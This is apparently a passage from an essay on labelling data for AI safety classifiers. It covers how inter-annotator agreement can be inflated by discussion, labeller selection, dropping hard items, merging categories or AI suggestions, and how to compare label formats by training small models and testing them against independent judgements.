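Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, needed labels for a much narrower question. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* gives the definition of an injury that its researchers "ended up with". A story continuation counted if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an earlier one was worse than expected. The injury had to begin before the end of the text and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted. A shared document covered further edge cases.

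Each clause settles a question labellers might otherwise disagree on, such as whether a slap counts. Labellers also had to show they understood the task by matching the researchers' answers on ten test items.

Two labellers disagreed on only 0.39% of about 100,000 ordinary test stories. If both flagged about the same number of stories as describing an injury, each matched roughly 92% of the other's flags, so the low disagreement rate doesn't hide many missed injuries, even though only 2.4% of the stories described one. On stories that people had written to fool the classifier, labellers disagreed 10.2% of the time, 26 times as often. The definition of injury was the same, so a pilot that used only ordinary stories would have made it look much clearer than it was.

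Safety teams still follow a similar process. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), a system that detects unsafe reasoning in models that handle images and text, three experts independently labelled 50 items. "Harmful" meant that the text gave detailed guidance for causing harm. "Potentially harmful" meant that it showed an intention to help but gave no concrete steps, or that it gave harmless advice that someone could misuse. The experts discussed the ambiguous cases until they agreed on all of them. They later reported a kappa of 0.74 on a set of disputed items.

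### Agreement that rises for the wrong reasons

The experts' kappa shows that people who have settled their differences in discussion can label consistently, but not that other people using the written definitions would choose the same labels. Discussion can have a large effect. In the 2020 OpenAI paper, researchers agreed with one another on about 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed.

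Selecting labellers can have a similar effect. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a rough cut-off for accepting labellers, and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, as Coyne notes. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a study of marking errors in text, 230 people did a qualification task. The researchers invited the 50 whose answers were close enough to their own, and 45 accepted.

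Training labellers in meetings is legitimate if they are supposed to apply the designers' judgement. It is misleading if the developer then presents the labels as independent evidence or as the public's view. Training can also teach everyone the same misreading. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that if labellers need training, the guidelines are deficient, and the team should write down whatever the training taught. A team can test whether it has done so by giving the text to people who weren't in the meetings. If they agree with each other much less than the trained labellers do, the training has made labellers more consistent without improving the question.

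Deleting hard items also raises agreement, without making labellers any more consistent. If labellers agree on 95% of 80 easy items and 50% of 20 hard ones, they agree on 86% overall, but on 95% once the hard items are deleted. In *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* (2026), researchers refined their guidelines and held calibration sessions until kappa passed 0.75. During the main labelling, they discarded every item on which all three labellers gave different answers for any one quality.

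Discarding such items may help training, as the filtering in HelpSteer2-Preference did. But users will still send the chatbot hard cases, so the team should keep these items in the test set and report agreement with and without them.

Merging categories cannot lower raw agreement, because two answers that already match still match after the merger. Suppose two labellers sort 100 replies as "safe", "potentially harmful" or "harmful". They agree on 75 replies. On 20, one labeller answers "potentially harmful" and the other "harmful", and on the remaining five, one answers "safe" and the other "potentially harmful". Merging the two harmful categories raises agreement from 75% to 95%, and merging all three raises it to 100%.

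If the filter blocks both instructions for causing harm and risky advice, the labels don't need to distinguish them, and merging is sensible. Ferrao and colleagues similarly reduced their four-point scale to two classes before calculating kappa. But if the developer wants to block the instructions and only add a warning to the advice, a merged label doesn't show which replies to block. This is one reason to write that decision down before anyone sees the results.

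Changing what counts as one item can have the same effect. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about a team labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Labellers couldn't tell whether to record a stereotype once per exchange or each time it came up, so the team made each item a longer passage to improve agreement. This meant the team could no longer count repetitions, even though hearing a claim five times may influence a jury more than hearing it once.

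Labellers can also agree because they all saw the same AI suggestion. If most of them accept it, agreement will be high even when the suggestion is wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 1,230 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company reports. Some had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, so accepting a wrong figure was easier. Eckman's talk cites the experiment as evidence that suggestions can bias labels.

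### Training a small model on each format

A format can pass all these checks and still produce poor training data, for example if labellers consistently rate long, polite replies as safe. If the team tests the model on more labels from the same format, the model will score well because the test contains the same mistake.

The team should therefore train a small model on the labels from each format and test both models on labels collected another way. In the medicines example, pharmacists could judge a separate set of replies by deciding directly whether to hold each one back. The results might look like this invented example:

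| Format of the training labels | Accuracy on labels from the same format | Accuracy on pharmacists' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 88% | 71% |
| Three yes/no questions | 82% | 79% |

The rating scale does better in the first column, but the yes/no questions produce the better filter. With 400 replies judged by pharmacists, the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 3 points, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The team must first convert both kinds of label into the same decision, for example by holding back replies rated 3 or above. It should choose that cut-off without looking at the test set.

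Kern and colleagues' experiment is a good model for the procedure. They kept the test tweets out of training, trained each model ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results, because a single run can do well by chance. They also gradually increased the amount of training data, and found that models needed more hate speech labels to reach acceptable accuracy when the labels came from the layout in which people judged every tweet for offensive language first. This difference matters to a team with a small budget, even if the formats end up equally accurate.

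However, none of the five sets of test labels was an independent standard. If all the labellers overlooked the same kind of hate speech, a model could score well in every layout and still miss it. The pharmacists are worth paying for because their answers provide an independent standard.

The outside test also has to match the decision. Harvey and colleagues describe a project in which people labelled emotions in videos moment by moment, but practitioners judged the labels by whether a model could predict if someone was generally sad. A model can pass that test even if many of the labels are wrong.

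A small model can also reveal information that shouldn't be in the labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a model could identify who wrote particular examples in widely used language datasets. If a model can predict a reply's safety label from its length alone, the team should check whether labellers are using length as a shortcut.
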